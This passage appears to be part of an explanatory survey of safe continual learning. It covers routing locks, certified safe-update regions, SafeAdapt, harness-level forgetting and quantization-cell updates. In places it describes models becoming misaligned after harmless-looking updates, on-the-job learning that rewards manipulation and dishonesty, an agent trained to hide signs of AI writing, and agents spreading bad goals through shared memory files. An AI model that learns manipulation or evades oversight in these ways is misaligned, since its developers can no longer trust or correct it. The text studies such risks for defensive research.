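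The paper's own system, Latent-LoRA, has a router that needs no such training. The router averages the frozen base model's numerical codes for the words in an input, compares the result with statistics stored for each task, and blends the adapters according to how likely each task is. The average loss was 0.01 points, and the final score was 48.6, against 16.9 for elastic weight consolidation. Results were similar on language models with up to 13 billion weights.

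Rahimi Azghan and colleagues say old behaviour can still change in two ways: the router can give weight to the wrong adapter, and adapters can interfere when the system blends them. They expect trouble with tasks whose inputs look alike, such as judging the sentiment of two kinds of review. Their benchmarks mostly had tasks that were easy to tell apart. Requests to a chatbot are less distinct, and a harmful request may look much like a harmless one.

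Other current systems route in a similar way without locking anything. *CaLLM* (2026) reuses an existing adapter when new material resembles earlier material and creates a new one otherwise. It can train a reused adapter further, so its adapters are not write-once.

### Keeping the base weights read-only

A frozen base may also make a system easier to govern. Mao (2026), in *From Application-Layer Simulation to Native Meta-Architecture*, argues that a change to a large model's weights has many connected effects, so it is hard to audit, trace to a cause or reverse. Mao would therefore make the pretrained weights permanently read-only and let the system learn only by changing material stored outside them. An operator can copy that material and compare versions. The system would record each change's cause and a digital fingerprint of the state before and after it.

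For a system like CodeBot, this would give investigators far fewer weights to examine. Latent-LoRA adds only about 82,000 weights per task to a model with 13 billion. An adapter's weights are no easier to interpret than any others, but investigators would know that everything the system learned after release was in the adapter. They could also switch the adapter off and see whether the problem went away.

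Mao's proposal is theoretical, and Mao accepts that a system limited in this way can learn less. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, tested the claim about reversal on two small versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model. Removing an added component restored the original outputs to within numerical precision. Konduru found no recovery after changing the weights directly, but that test assumed nobody had saved a copy of the original weights, though a careful developer would save one. Konduru also points out that a removable behaviour can still be harmful while in use.

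A read-only base also would not settle whether the system has legally changed. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) note in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that new routing logic can alter how software behaves even if the base weights stay the same. This may matter when deciding whether a change counts as a substantial modification under the EU's AI Act.

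### How Non-Interfering Weight Fields work

In Non-Interfering Weight Fields, Chaudhry puts the write-once lock on the router, a small network that selects which adapters to use for each input. The lock is meant to keep those selections the same for old tasks.

The base is Mistral-7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights, none of which change. Chaudhry adds a bank of 16 adapters at each of 224 places in the model. For any input, the system uses eight adapters from each bank. The output at one of these places is

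$$y = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{b \in C} g_b\,A_b B_b\,x$$

Here $x$ is the input and $W$ is the base model's fixed weight matrix. $A_b$ and $B_b$ are the two thin matrices that make up adapter $b$. Their shared dimension $r$ is 8, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale of 16. $C$ is the set of eight chosen adapters, and $g_b$ is the share given to adapter $b$. The shares sum to 1.

To choose the adapters, the system processes every input twice. After the first pass, it averages the model's internal signals, and a small network turns the average into a coordinate $z$, a list of 64 numbers between −1 and 1. The coordinate works like an address for the kind of input. A second small network, the field $F_\theta$, turns the address into a score for every adapter in each of the model's 32 layers. ($\theta$ stands for the field's own weights, about 200,000 of them.) The system picks the eight adapters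 with the highest scores in each layer and sets their shares by

$$g_b = \frac{e^{s_b}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{s_c}}$$

where $s_b$ is the score of adapter $b$. The second pass uses these adapters to produce the answer. Nobody has to tell the system which task it is doing.

When training on the first task ends, the developer commits it. The system runs all the training examples through the model, collects their coordinates, and calculates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the coordinates spread in each direction. It then measures how far any coordinate lies from the centre of the old task:

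$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to steps in directions where the old coordinates barely vary. The committed region contains every $z$ with $d(z) \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is set so that the region includes 95% of the training examples.

The system next picks $M$ anchor points $a_1, \dots, a_M$ inside the region and records the field's scores at each one, written here as $F_{\text{old}}(a_j)$. While the model learns the second task, the lock loss penalises any change in those scores:

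$$L_{\text{lock}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\lVert F_\theta(a_j) - F_{\text{old}}(a_j)\big\rVert^2$$

The double bars mean the system squares the change in each score and adds up the squares. The loss is zero only if every score at every anchor point is unchanged.

A separation loss pushes the new task's coordinates out of the old region:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \text{average of } \big[\max(0,\ \tau + m - d(z))\big]^2$$

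The average covers the new task's examples, and $m$ is an optional safety margin. If $\tau$ were 9 and $m$ were 0, an example at distance 7 would add a penalty of 4 and an example at distance 10 would add nothing. Training on the second task minimises

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + 5\,L_{\text{lock}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{sep}}$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next piece of text. Chaudhry's full formula has one more term, but it is constant in these experiments and does not affect training.

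Chaudhry says this avoids the weaknesses of elastic weight consolidation. The field can change freely outside the committed region, and the locks for different tasks should not conflict if their regions do not overlap. If the adapters fill up, a developer can add more without slowing each answer, since the system still uses only eight from each bank. Chaudhry calls the result a structural guarantee against forgetting, although the lock loss is itself a penalty. Chaudhry also compares committed capabilities to software versions that a developer can extend or roll back.

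### What the experiment found

Chaudhry trained the system on 4,000 general instruction-following examples, committed that task with 256 anchor points, and then trained on 4,000 coding examples. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Instructions, before code training | Instructions, after code training | Code | Needs task labels |
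|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 3.85 | 7.14 | 4.12 | No |
| One adapter for both tasks | 4.21 | 5.89 | 4.48 | No |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 4.21 | 5.12 | 4.55 | No |
| A separate adapter for each task | 4.21 | 4.21 | 4.55 | Yes |
| Non-Interfering Weight Fields | 4.35 | 4.35 | 4.62 | No |

Perplexity on the first task did not change after training on the second, but it rose by 40% when one adapter was trained on both tasks in turn. Retention depended mainly on the lock loss. First-task perplexity rose by 30.6% without it, compared with only 0.2% without the separation loss.

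Two separate adapters also forgot nothing, and they did slightly better on both tasks. They needed about 13 million trained weights, while Chaudhry's system needed 323 million and two passes through the model for every answer. The advantage of Chaudhry's system is that it routes inputs automatically, while separate adapters work only if someone says which task each input belongs to. Latent-LoRA also routes automatically, and its test on 15 tasks is stronger evidence that automatic routing can work over a long sequence of tasks.

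Chaudhry tested only two tasks, general instructions and code, which are fairly easy for a router to tell apart. Two similar skills would be harder. The argument against soft penalties is about what happens as more tasks are added, so two tasks barely test it. One of Chaudhry's charts shows forgetting under elastic weight consolidation rising over a longer sequence while the new method stays at zero. But Chaudhry lists the limit of two tasks among the work's shortcomings, so it is unclear what the chart's results beyond two tasks are based on.

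The perplexities are also uncertain. The results table gives 4.35 for the first task, but the caption of a training chart gives a validation perplexity (measured on examples held back from training) of 2.49. For code, the two figures are 4.62 and about 2.6. Chaudhry may have measured them on different text, but does not explain the gap. Only the 4.35 has a matching measurement after the second task, so the finding of zero forgetting depends on it.

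## The case for certifying a range of safe updates

A lock on weights also blocks harmless changes, such as the move from (1, 1) to (3, −1) in the two-weight model. Some researchers would instead protect a specified behaviour, letting every weight change but only within a region where that behaviour is proven to persist.

Proponents of certification want a proof that covers a region of weights because a developer who tests one set of weights learns little about those nearby. According to *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a language model can pass standard tests of its answers and still become severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking update.

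### A definition of a safe update

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start from the developer's requirement. It consists of a score $\varphi$ for how badly the model does on an example, and a limit $\delta$ on the average score. In their experiments $\varphi$ measures wrong answers, so a $\delta$ of 0.1 demands at least 90% accuracy. A training procedure $M$ is "$\delta$-safe" if

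$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(w + M(w, D),\, x,\, y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every dataset } D$$

Here $w$ is the current weights, and $M(w, D)$ is the change the procedure makes to them when training on new data $D$. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over old-task inputs $x$ and their correct answers $y$.

The guarantee must hold for every possible $D$, even one that an attacker chose. A developer can therefore have the guarantee before training starts and need not retest the old task afterwards. The definition does not require the model to learn anything, so a procedure that never changes the weights is $\delta$-safe if the model met the requirement to begin with. The definition is also looser than Li and colleagues' model developmental safety, because it lets a protected task get worse until it reaches the limit.

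To satisfy the definition, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a certified region around the current weights, which they call a locally invariant domain. It is a region $T$, all in one piece, that contains $w$ and in which every setting $w'$ meets the requirement:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(w',\, x,\, y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } w' \text{ in } T$$

If training can only end inside $T$, the update is $\delta$-safe.

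### Projection with one weight

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight $w$, currently 1. The old task requires the output for an input of 1 to be within 0.2 of 1, so the certified region runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The loss on a new task is $(w - 1.5)^2$, so the proposed weight after training is 1.5. The developer then projects the proposal, which means moving it to the nearest point in the region, 1.2.

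| | Weight | Error on the old task | Loss on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Training without projection | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Training with projection | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The model gets 64% of the possible improvement on the new task. More training cannot recover the other 36%, because it would move the weight to 1.5 again and projection would bring it back to 1.2. The result would also be 1.2 if the best weight for the new data were 50.

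Error on the old task also rises, from 0 to $\delta$, the most that the developer said was acceptable. New training often pulls the model towards the edge of the region, so a developer should set $\delta$ at a level they could accept permanently.

In a full network, the region can be a box with a lower and an upper limit for every weight. Projection then moves any weight outside its limits to the nearest limit, as in the example, usually after every training step. Projection works with any training method because it acts only on the weights the method produces.

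Each later task adds its own region of acceptable weights. Suppose the developer would accept a loss of up to 0.16 on the new task, which allows any weight from 1.1 to 1.9. To protect both tasks, the weight has to stay between 1.1 and 1.2, where the two regions overlap. If a third task needs a weight of at least 1.3, the model cannot meet that task's standard while protecting the first two, so no range can be certified for all three.

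### Finding a region

A larger region gives training more settings to choose from, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues want the largest one. Finding it exactly is intractable because it could have any shape. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) met the same obstacle when they designed InterContiNet, the forerunner of this method. They note in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* that even finding where two regions of arbitrary shape overlap is NP-hard, which means that no known fast method works in every case. The overlap of two boxes is easy to find because, for each weight, it runs from the higher of the two lower limits to the lower of the two upper limits.

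A box can leave out much of the safe region. In the two-weight model, the answer to task A is $w_1 + w_2$. If any answer from 1.5 to 2.5 is acceptable, the safe region is an infinite diagonal strip, and the ideal setting (3, −1) lies in the middle of it. But a safe box that contains the starting point (1, 1) includes $w_2 = 1$, so $w_1$ cannot exceed 1.5 anywhere in the box. The answer to task B is then at most 1.5, when it should be 3. The framework of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also allows zonotopes, shapes whose sides can slant, and a long slanted shape could follow the strip as far as (3, −1), but the algorithm they work out in detail uses boxes.

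To prove that a box is safe, a program passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If an input of 2 is multiplied by a weight between 0.8 and 1.2, the result lies between 1.6 and 2.4, and that range goes into the next layer. At the end, each possible answer has a range of scores. The program counts the example as safe only if the lowest score for the right answer is higher than the highest score for any wrong one. This technique, called interval bound propagation, takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

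The ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Suppose a layer subtracts a signal from a copy of that signal. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent. For a signal between 0.8 and 1.2, it gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. This extra width builds up from layer to layer, and the program has to shrink the box to complete the proof.

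The search for a large box tries to raise

$$\text{size}(T) + \lambda\left(\delta - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varphi_{\text{worst}}(T,\, x_i,\, y_i)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of old-task examples and $\varphi_{\text{worst}}$ is the bound on the worst score anywhere in the box. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the box breaks the requirement, so that safety counts for more and size for less. Accuracy changes in jumps, which gives the search no slope to follow. The program therefore uses the probability that the model assigns to the right answer as a smooth substitute, and afterwards certifies the finished box on real accuracy.

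Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the largest box was not the most useful one, because the search gained size by widening the limits on weights that barely affected the output while holding the decisive weights almost still. The two-weight model has a similar problem. Its largest box is the square from 0.75 to 1.25, which lets the answer to B reach 1.25, whereas a box that fixes $w_2$ at 1 and gives all the room to $w_1$ lets it reach 1.5. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them when the new task arrives. A developer who already has a few examples of the next task, which the researchers call a look-ahead buffer, can also reserve room for the weights that task will need.

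### Correcting for a finite sample

The program checks a box on a limited number of examples, but the definition concerns the average over all inputs of the same kind. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality supplies the correction. For a confidence of $1-\beta$, the developer needs

$$\text{worst-case average on the sample} \;\le\; \delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

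Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that true accuracy will stay at 90% or more. With 1,000 examples, the correction is 0.039, so the box must keep at least 93.9% accuracy on the sample. With 10,000 examples, 91.2% is enough. With only 100, the correction exceeds 0.10, so no box can qualify, even with perfect accuracy on the sample.

The inequality assumes that the examples played no part in choosing the box. Otherwise, the search can fit the box to quirks of the sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for examples held out from training, but their written algorithm passes each task's training data to the step that computes its region. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) is stricter on a related problem, requiring the developer to fix the region before seeing the validation sample.

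### Certified and measured accuracy

InterContiNet gives the clearest comparison between the accuracy a proof guarantees and the accuracy a model retains. After each task, it shrinks that task's box of allowed weights until the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the measured accuracy. Every later box must fit inside the earlier ones.

In one test on pictures of clothing, the network had 95.3% accuracy after its first task. With the fraction set at 95%, accuracy on that task was guaranteed to stay at or above about 90.5%. With the fraction set at 5%, the guaranteed minimum was under 5%, but measured accuracy stayed above 90% throughout. A low guarantee is therefore weak evidence that a model will forget. These guarantees covered only the training examples, with no correction for new inputs.

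Wołczyk and colleagues also trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each. The table gives the average accuracy on all five tasks after the last task. Learning without Forgetting, one of the baselines, trains the new model to match the old model's outputs, but without any guarantee.

| Method | Task named | Task not named, two answers | Task not named, ten answers |
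|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 96.3% | 64.6% | 19.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.0% | 76.9% | 18.9% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 97.0% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% |
| All tasks trained together | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

InterContiNet performed best when the network was given the task's identity. Without this information, Learning without Forgetting retained more, and every method performed far worse than a network trained on all the digits at once.

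Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran a similar test on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and one final layer. Over 100 runs, their method was competitive with elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting in the two harder settings, and also gave a certified minimum. Average accuracy still fell as tasks accumulated. InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. They note that InterContiNet's published settings include learning rates from 1,000 down to $10^{-20}$.

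The choice of box had a large effect on new learning. Within an ordinary box, the digit network averaged 20% accuracy on a second pair of digits. Fixing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the old pair, and computing the box for the rest, raised this to 39%. With look-ahead examples, the researchers could free only the 17.5% of weights that mattered most to the new pair, and accuracy reached 73%. Results varied widely between runs, but a developer who knows roughly what comes next seems to lose much less accuracy on the new task.

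In the tests on larger models, training could change only a small part of each model. For CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, the researchers trained all of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on one pair of objects, such as cats and trucks. On later pairs, they trained only the classifier at the end.

The hate speech experiment trained a single linear layer to classify embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. The embeddings came from five models, including ones from OpenAI and Alibaba. The layer was first trained on Jigsaw, a collection of toxic and harmless comments, and then on each of five other datasets. In every pairing, the method certified a useful minimum for accuracy on Jigsaw, sometimes slightly reducing accuracy on the new dataset. Another experiment took a classifier that sorted English text into negative, neutral and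 positive, and trained it further on other languages. Its accuracy on those languages was close to that achieved with elastic weight consolidation, and occasionally better, and the method again certified a minimum for English.

The hate-speech comparison is weaker than it looks because its baseline used one embedding model, M2-BERT, for every dataset. A classifier built on better embeddings could beat that baseline regardless of how it was trained. The tests certified small classifiers attached to language models. The language models themselves never changed, and no test certified a model that writes text. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues still present the results as evidence that guarantees can preserve alignment in practical language systems.

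Computing the regions is practical at this scale. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds with the new method, compared with about 15 for elastic weight consolidation and 70 for InterContiNet.

### SafeAdapt and forbidden actions

An average over old inputs is more suitable for a classifier than for an agent. When an agent's behaviour changes, it encounters different situations, so those the old version met are no longer a representative sample. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to reinforcement learning without using a sample.

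The method assumes that an engineer can supply a rule that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to a forbidden state. A program applies the rule to every state and lists those where at least one action is unsafe. The agent counts as safe if its top-ranked action is safe in every listed state. This requirement is much stricter than doing well on average, since a single unsafe choice violates it.

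The top-ranked action can change abruptly as the weights change, so the search needs a smooth substitute here too. SafeAdapt uses the total probability that the agent gives to the safe actions in a state. If there are $k$ safe actions and their total is above $k/(k+1)$, the top-ranked action must be safe. With two safe actions, for example, a total above 2/3 means at least one of them has more than 1/3, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3. SafeAdapt finds a box in which the total stays high enough in every listed state, and projects the weights back into it after every training step.

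The proof depends on four assumptions:

- The states and actions are finite in number.
- Every dangerous state offers at least one safe action.
- The original agent is already safe, by the margin that the smooth substitute requires.
- In use, the agent always takes its top-ranked action and never picks at random.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes in the ice, and the holes are in different places in the second task. The networks had two layers of 64 units. The table gives averages for a standard 4×4 map and for an 8×8 map with a different layout.

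| Map and method | Dangerous squares with a safe choice, old task | Runs without a fall, old task | Goal reached, old task | Goal reached, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, no constraint | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 4×4, elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| 4×4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 8×8, no constraint | 49% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 8×8, elastic weight consolidation | 79% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
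| 8×8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% | 88% |

On the small map, the guarantee did not reduce performance on the new task. On the large map, the agent never learned to reach the new goal in about one run in eight. The results for elastic weight consolidation also show that a high average can mislead. On the small map, its agent chose a safe action in 94% of the dangerous squares but still fell into a hole in 40% of its runs, presumably because its few mistakes lay on its usual path.

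In the other world, Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones on a 5×5 grid. Neither baseline collected a poisoned apple when the researchers ran it on the old layout, so an ordinary test run would have missed that both would, on average, choose wrongly in 7% of the dangerous states. SafeAdapt would have chosen safely in all of them, and it matched unconstrained training on the new layout.

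SafeAdapt's score on the old layout fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same drop as with no constraint. The agent remained cautious but lost about half its skill, because the certificate covered only caution. Anisimov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee that any setting inside the region can reach the goal in either task. In Frozen Lake, for example, an agent that walked in circles forever would still satisfy the certificate.

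### Writing the requirement

A developer could certify skill as well by adding a second requirement, but someone has to think of that requirement and turn it into a score that a program can compute. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues deliberately leave $\varphi$ open, so a developer can use any score with an upper and a lower limit. That works well for accuracy on labelled pictures. For a chatbot, the developer would need a formula for whether a free-form answer is harmful, and the proof's reliability would depend on how well that formula identified harm.

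An average can also hide a serious loss, as Li and colleagues warned. Suppose a developer certifies that a model will refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests of the kinds in a test set, and 3% of those requests concern biological weapons. An update could make the model answer all the requests about biological weapons without breaking the guarantee. A separate requirement for biological weapons would rule out such an update, but it would need a large sample of its own, and each added requirement could shrink the region of certified updates but never enlarge it.

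SafeAdapt avoids averages by checking every dangerous state, which is possible on a grid of 64 squares, but nobody can list every dangerous request a person might type. Like Li and colleagues' bound, the statistical guarantee does not cover new kinds of input, such as a new style of jailbreak. Anisimov and colleagues suggest probabilistic proofs for settings too complex to check completely, but these would bring back some of the uncertainty SafeAdapt removed.

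The guarantee also depends on the cooperation of whoever does the training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues imagine a company that publishes a model with its certified region, so that customers can fine-tune it without eroding its safety training. The company could easily check a customer's version by comparing each weight with its two limits, but someone who has downloaded the weights can skip the projection. The method suits a developer who wants to avoid accidents, or a manufacturer who has to show a regulator such as the FDA that planned changes will be safe.

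### Room for later tasks

Each new task either shrinks the overlap between regions or leaves it the same size. If the overlap shrinks to a single point, the weights are locked. The overlap may also exclude the weights that a later safety fix would need.

Wołczyk and colleagues accept that a long series of tasks could use up all the room, and that somebody could design data to make this happen, but they say elastic weight consolidation and PackNet run the same risk. In their experiments, even the strictest setting left some room. On 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100, photographs of 100 kinds of object, InterContiNet was still learning at the end and did about as well as other methods that restrict the weights. Learning without Forgetting beat all of them by a wide margin, which Wołczyk and colleagues see as a strong reason to study methods that constrain a network's outputs directly.

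Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues offer another way to regain room for safe updates. If the developer keeps some examples of the old tasks, the program can compute a new region around the current weights that covers all of those tasks at once, instead of taking the overlap of old boxes, each of which may have been smaller than necessary. On the hardest digit test, a large store of examples let the method outperform A-GEM, an established technique that also reuses old data. The drawback, as with any replay, is having to store the old data.

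### Scale

Interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper and wider. A small range in an early layer grows as it passes through each later layer, so the program can let early weights change only slightly. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep enough network, the early layers may be effectively frozen while the last ones can still change. The certified region then looks much like what lock designers use, a frozen base with trainable parts on top. The approach differs most from those locks in small networks, where every weight can still change meaningfully.

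Some common components also cause difficulty. InterContiNet cannot handle batch normalisation, which rescales signals using running statistics that later training will change. The method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues assumes activation functions that never fall as their input rises. They say there are workarounds, which the method would need for many current language models, whose activation functions dip slightly before they rise.

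On scale, they mainly reply that the mathematics applies to a starting model of any size, and that tighter bounds on the network would enlarge the regions without changing the framework. Techniques for tighter bounds exist, but they need more computation. Progress by October 2026 was limited. When Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker applied related proofs to language models with between one billion and slightly over two billion weights, they again trained only a classifier on top and found that their bounds loosened with depth.

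Developers who want to protect a whole language model have to rely on tests. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that its safety behaviour survives later fine-tuning. The researchers applied it to Mistral and Qwen models, then fine-tuned every weight on general instructions or school mathematics. Ordinary safety training gave higher safety scores when the models had changed only a little, but the robust method preserved the scores better as fine-tuning continued. The two methods gave similar results on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. These findings cover only the updates that the researchers tried, and fine-tuning on another dataset could still undo the safety training.

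## The case for reversible updates and repeated testing

Locks and certified regions aim to prevent bad updates. Other researchers expect some updates to go wrong whatever a developer does, so they want every change to be easy to read, undo and retest. They don't think any part of the system has to be permanent.

### The last-mover advantage

Safety training now comes near the end of a model's development, and nothing changes the weights between the final tests and release. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, continual learning would end this "last-mover advantage", because whatever a system learned in use would come after its safety training and could override it.

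Developers can choose their training data carefully, but a system that learns on the job learns whatever makes it score well at that job. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time, and to salespeople, who often get better at manipulation. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

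Continual learning would weaken two existing protections. Some developers filter dangerous material out of a model's original training data, which the post calls the strongest current defence against people who fine-tune a model to cause harm. A system that keeps learning could pick up the missing material later, and an attacker could supply it one example at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole dataset. Testing before release would also be less informative, because a system in use might have months of memories, many of them consequences of earlier ones, and evaluators would struggle to invent a realistic set in advance.

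How much this matters depends on whether updates are bounded and legible. Bounded updates can move a system only a limited distance from the version that evaluators tested, and legible ones leave a record that people can read. Plain-text notes are easy to read, and a filter can check what the system kept as well as what it saw. Weight updates are usually less legible, although researchers may learn to interpret some of them.

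If everything an agent has learned is stored in text files, the agent can spread bad goals by copying those files to other agents, without stealing any weights. The post treats this as a smaller concern than unreadable memories shared among many agents.

A more basic objection is that text may not be enough. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, whom the post quotes, doubts that language models can learn in the open-ended way that let humans invent one new field after another. He argues that if they can, they will need to update their weights. According to the post, text may be enough for most jobs but not for the hardest research, such as work on cancer. Companies might then use weight-updating agents internally, and competition from open models could push them to release such agents too.

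A developer could regain some control over how each day's version behaves by repeating a little safety training before it goes live. Continual learning might even help, because developers could correct faults soon after they appeared. But according to the post, a method that teaches skills well may not teach safe behaviour equally well, and Chan considers safety training too expensive to repeat continually.

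### A survey of safety researchers

While writing the sequence, the team surveyed AI safety researchers and reported answers from nine of them. Every question was optional, so the totals differ between questions. "Transformative AI" here means AI that can do the work that accounts for most of the world's full-time jobs or wages.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will continually learning agents be widespread within three years? | 5 of 7 put the chance below 50%, and 3 of those put it below 30% |
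| Will the first transformative AI learn continually? | 4 of 6 put the chance above 50%, and 3 of those put it above 70% |
| Will such agents reflect on their goals? | 8 of 9 expected this |
| Will that reflection greatly change the goals of early transformative agents? | 3 of 7 expected this |

Everyone who answered thought continual learning would give attackers more ways to train a model for harm. But the answers all fell on the same side of the midpoint for only 3 of the 18 numerical questions. On each forecasting question, the highest and lowest estimates were 70 percentage points apart.

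Respondents were generally sceptical that researchers could make AI safer by speeding up work on safer designs. One doubted that a few researchers could change companies' choice of design, since so many people are already looking for one that works. Another suggested that companies have held back from continual learning because they cannot predict what users will write and so cannot control what a model learns.

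The team called the survey "fairly low-effort" and revised the sequence substantially afterwards. With so few respondents, the survey is better evidence of disagreement than of what will happen.

### Forgetting with fixed weights

A system that stores what it learns as text can still forget. *Harness Continual Learning* (Kang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose model never changes but whose "harness" does. The harness is everything around the model that shapes what it sees and does: prompts, memories, tools, written skills, and the rules for choosing among them. A new memory can change what the agent retrieves for an old question, and a rewritten skill can break a routine that used to work.

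In this system, a language model proposes changes to the harness after each batch of work. The system tries each change separately and installs it only if it improves results on the current task, produces valid output, and breaks no more than a set number of old test cases that the current version gets right.

Kang and colleagues tested how much this limit matters by giving an agent four tasks in turn, covering logic, school mathematics and two kinds of question that require several facts. They kept 80 test cases from each earlier task to check updates and measured the results on separate questions. They defined forgetting as the average drop from each earlier task's best score.

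| Old cases an update may break | Final average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.25% | 0.39 points |
| 1 | 63.46% | 1.22 points |
| 3 | 62.04% | 2.00 points |
| No limit | 60.13% | 3.45 points |

The amount of forgetting varied with the model and the tasks. With Qwen3.6-27B on similar tasks, forgetting was 7.87 points without a limit and 1.27 with the strictest one. However, the strict version finished at 62.0%, the same as the model with no learning, while the unlimited version reached 66.15%. On simulated household tasks, forgetting was 10.94 points without a limit and 2.64 with one, and final success rates were almost equal. That limit was less reliable because a language model judged from past records whether an update would do harm, instead of rerunning the old tasks. With a newer DeepSeek model, forgetting stayed below half a point with or without a limit.

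One cause of such losses is applying a lesson too widely. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, had an agent repair nine kinds of faulty program and save short written lessons. To be accepted, a new lesson had to help with the current kind of program without making the agent worse at any kind it had already met. In each of eight runs, the agent accepted a first lesson about errors at the boundaries of a range. Applying that lesson to every program lowered the agent's overall score in six of the runs, while applying it only to boundary errors lowered the score in none. The check missed the harm because the agent had not yet met the other kinds of program.

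This remedy depends on recognising which kind of program the agent is facing. The researchers supplied that information in the main experiments. When a trained router had to identify the kind of program instead, 14 of the 46 updates it accepted worsened performance on another kind. Adapters have the same weakness, because the system can apply stored knowledge in the wrong place even when that knowledge is intact.

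### Hiding updates in rounding intervals

Undoing a change to a model's weights usually requires a saved copy of the old ones. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, found a way to update weights so that the released file can still be recovered from the new weights.

The method relies on quantization, a common way to shrink a model by rounding its weights. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, along with a scale shared by a block of weights, so many different values round to the same code. If the available values near a weight are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, anything between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds to 0.5. Training can therefore move the weight from 0.5 to 0.53 without changing the rounded value.

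Liu and colleagues call this interval a cell. They calculate each updated weight as

$$w = \hat{w} + M\tanh(s\,u)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the weight in the released file, and $M$ is the distance from it to the nearer end of the cell, minus a small safety margin. Training adjusts $u$, which comes from two thin matrices like those in a LoRA adapter, and $s$ is fixed. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the weight cannot leave its cell, however large $u$ becomes. In the example, a safety margin of 1% of the cell's width gives $M = 0.049$, so the weight stays between 0.451 and 0.549.

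A developer can check the result by rounding every weight again and comparing the codes. The rounding has to use the original scales, because new scales could change the codes of weights that never moved. In the largest test, on a model with 27 billion weights, all 24 billion weights that the method covered rounded to their original codes. In two long runs on a smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell, which the researchers attribute to numerical rounding.

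The update comes as a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes, and deleting that file restores the released model exactly. An ordinary adapter stored in its own file is just as easy to remove. The cells also limit how far each weight can move, which seems to reduce side effects. In all 16 comparable runs, forcing an ordinary adapter's changes into the cells reduced the damage to the model's predictions on unrelated text.

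Together the cells form a box, like the certified regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, but nobody has proved that the model behaves acceptably throughout it. In one failed training run, the researchers moved every weight back into its cell and the model still had a perplexity of 2.1 million, while a working model of that size scores about 11 on similar text. They also underestimated how far the model's outputs would drift, by a factor of up to 383, when they tried to predict it from the size of the cells.

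For this reason, they do not "claim that the release's validation transfers to the updated model". The operator keeps a tested version to return to, but the updated model needs its own tests.

### What the hidden updates retained and cost

The main test used a published 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. The researchers taught it six batches of 500 facts. Half the training material for each new batch came from earlier batches, as in replay.

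| Batch | Recall when first learned | Share of that recall left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 101.2% |
| 3 | 65.9% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 48.3% | 119.2% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 102.1% |
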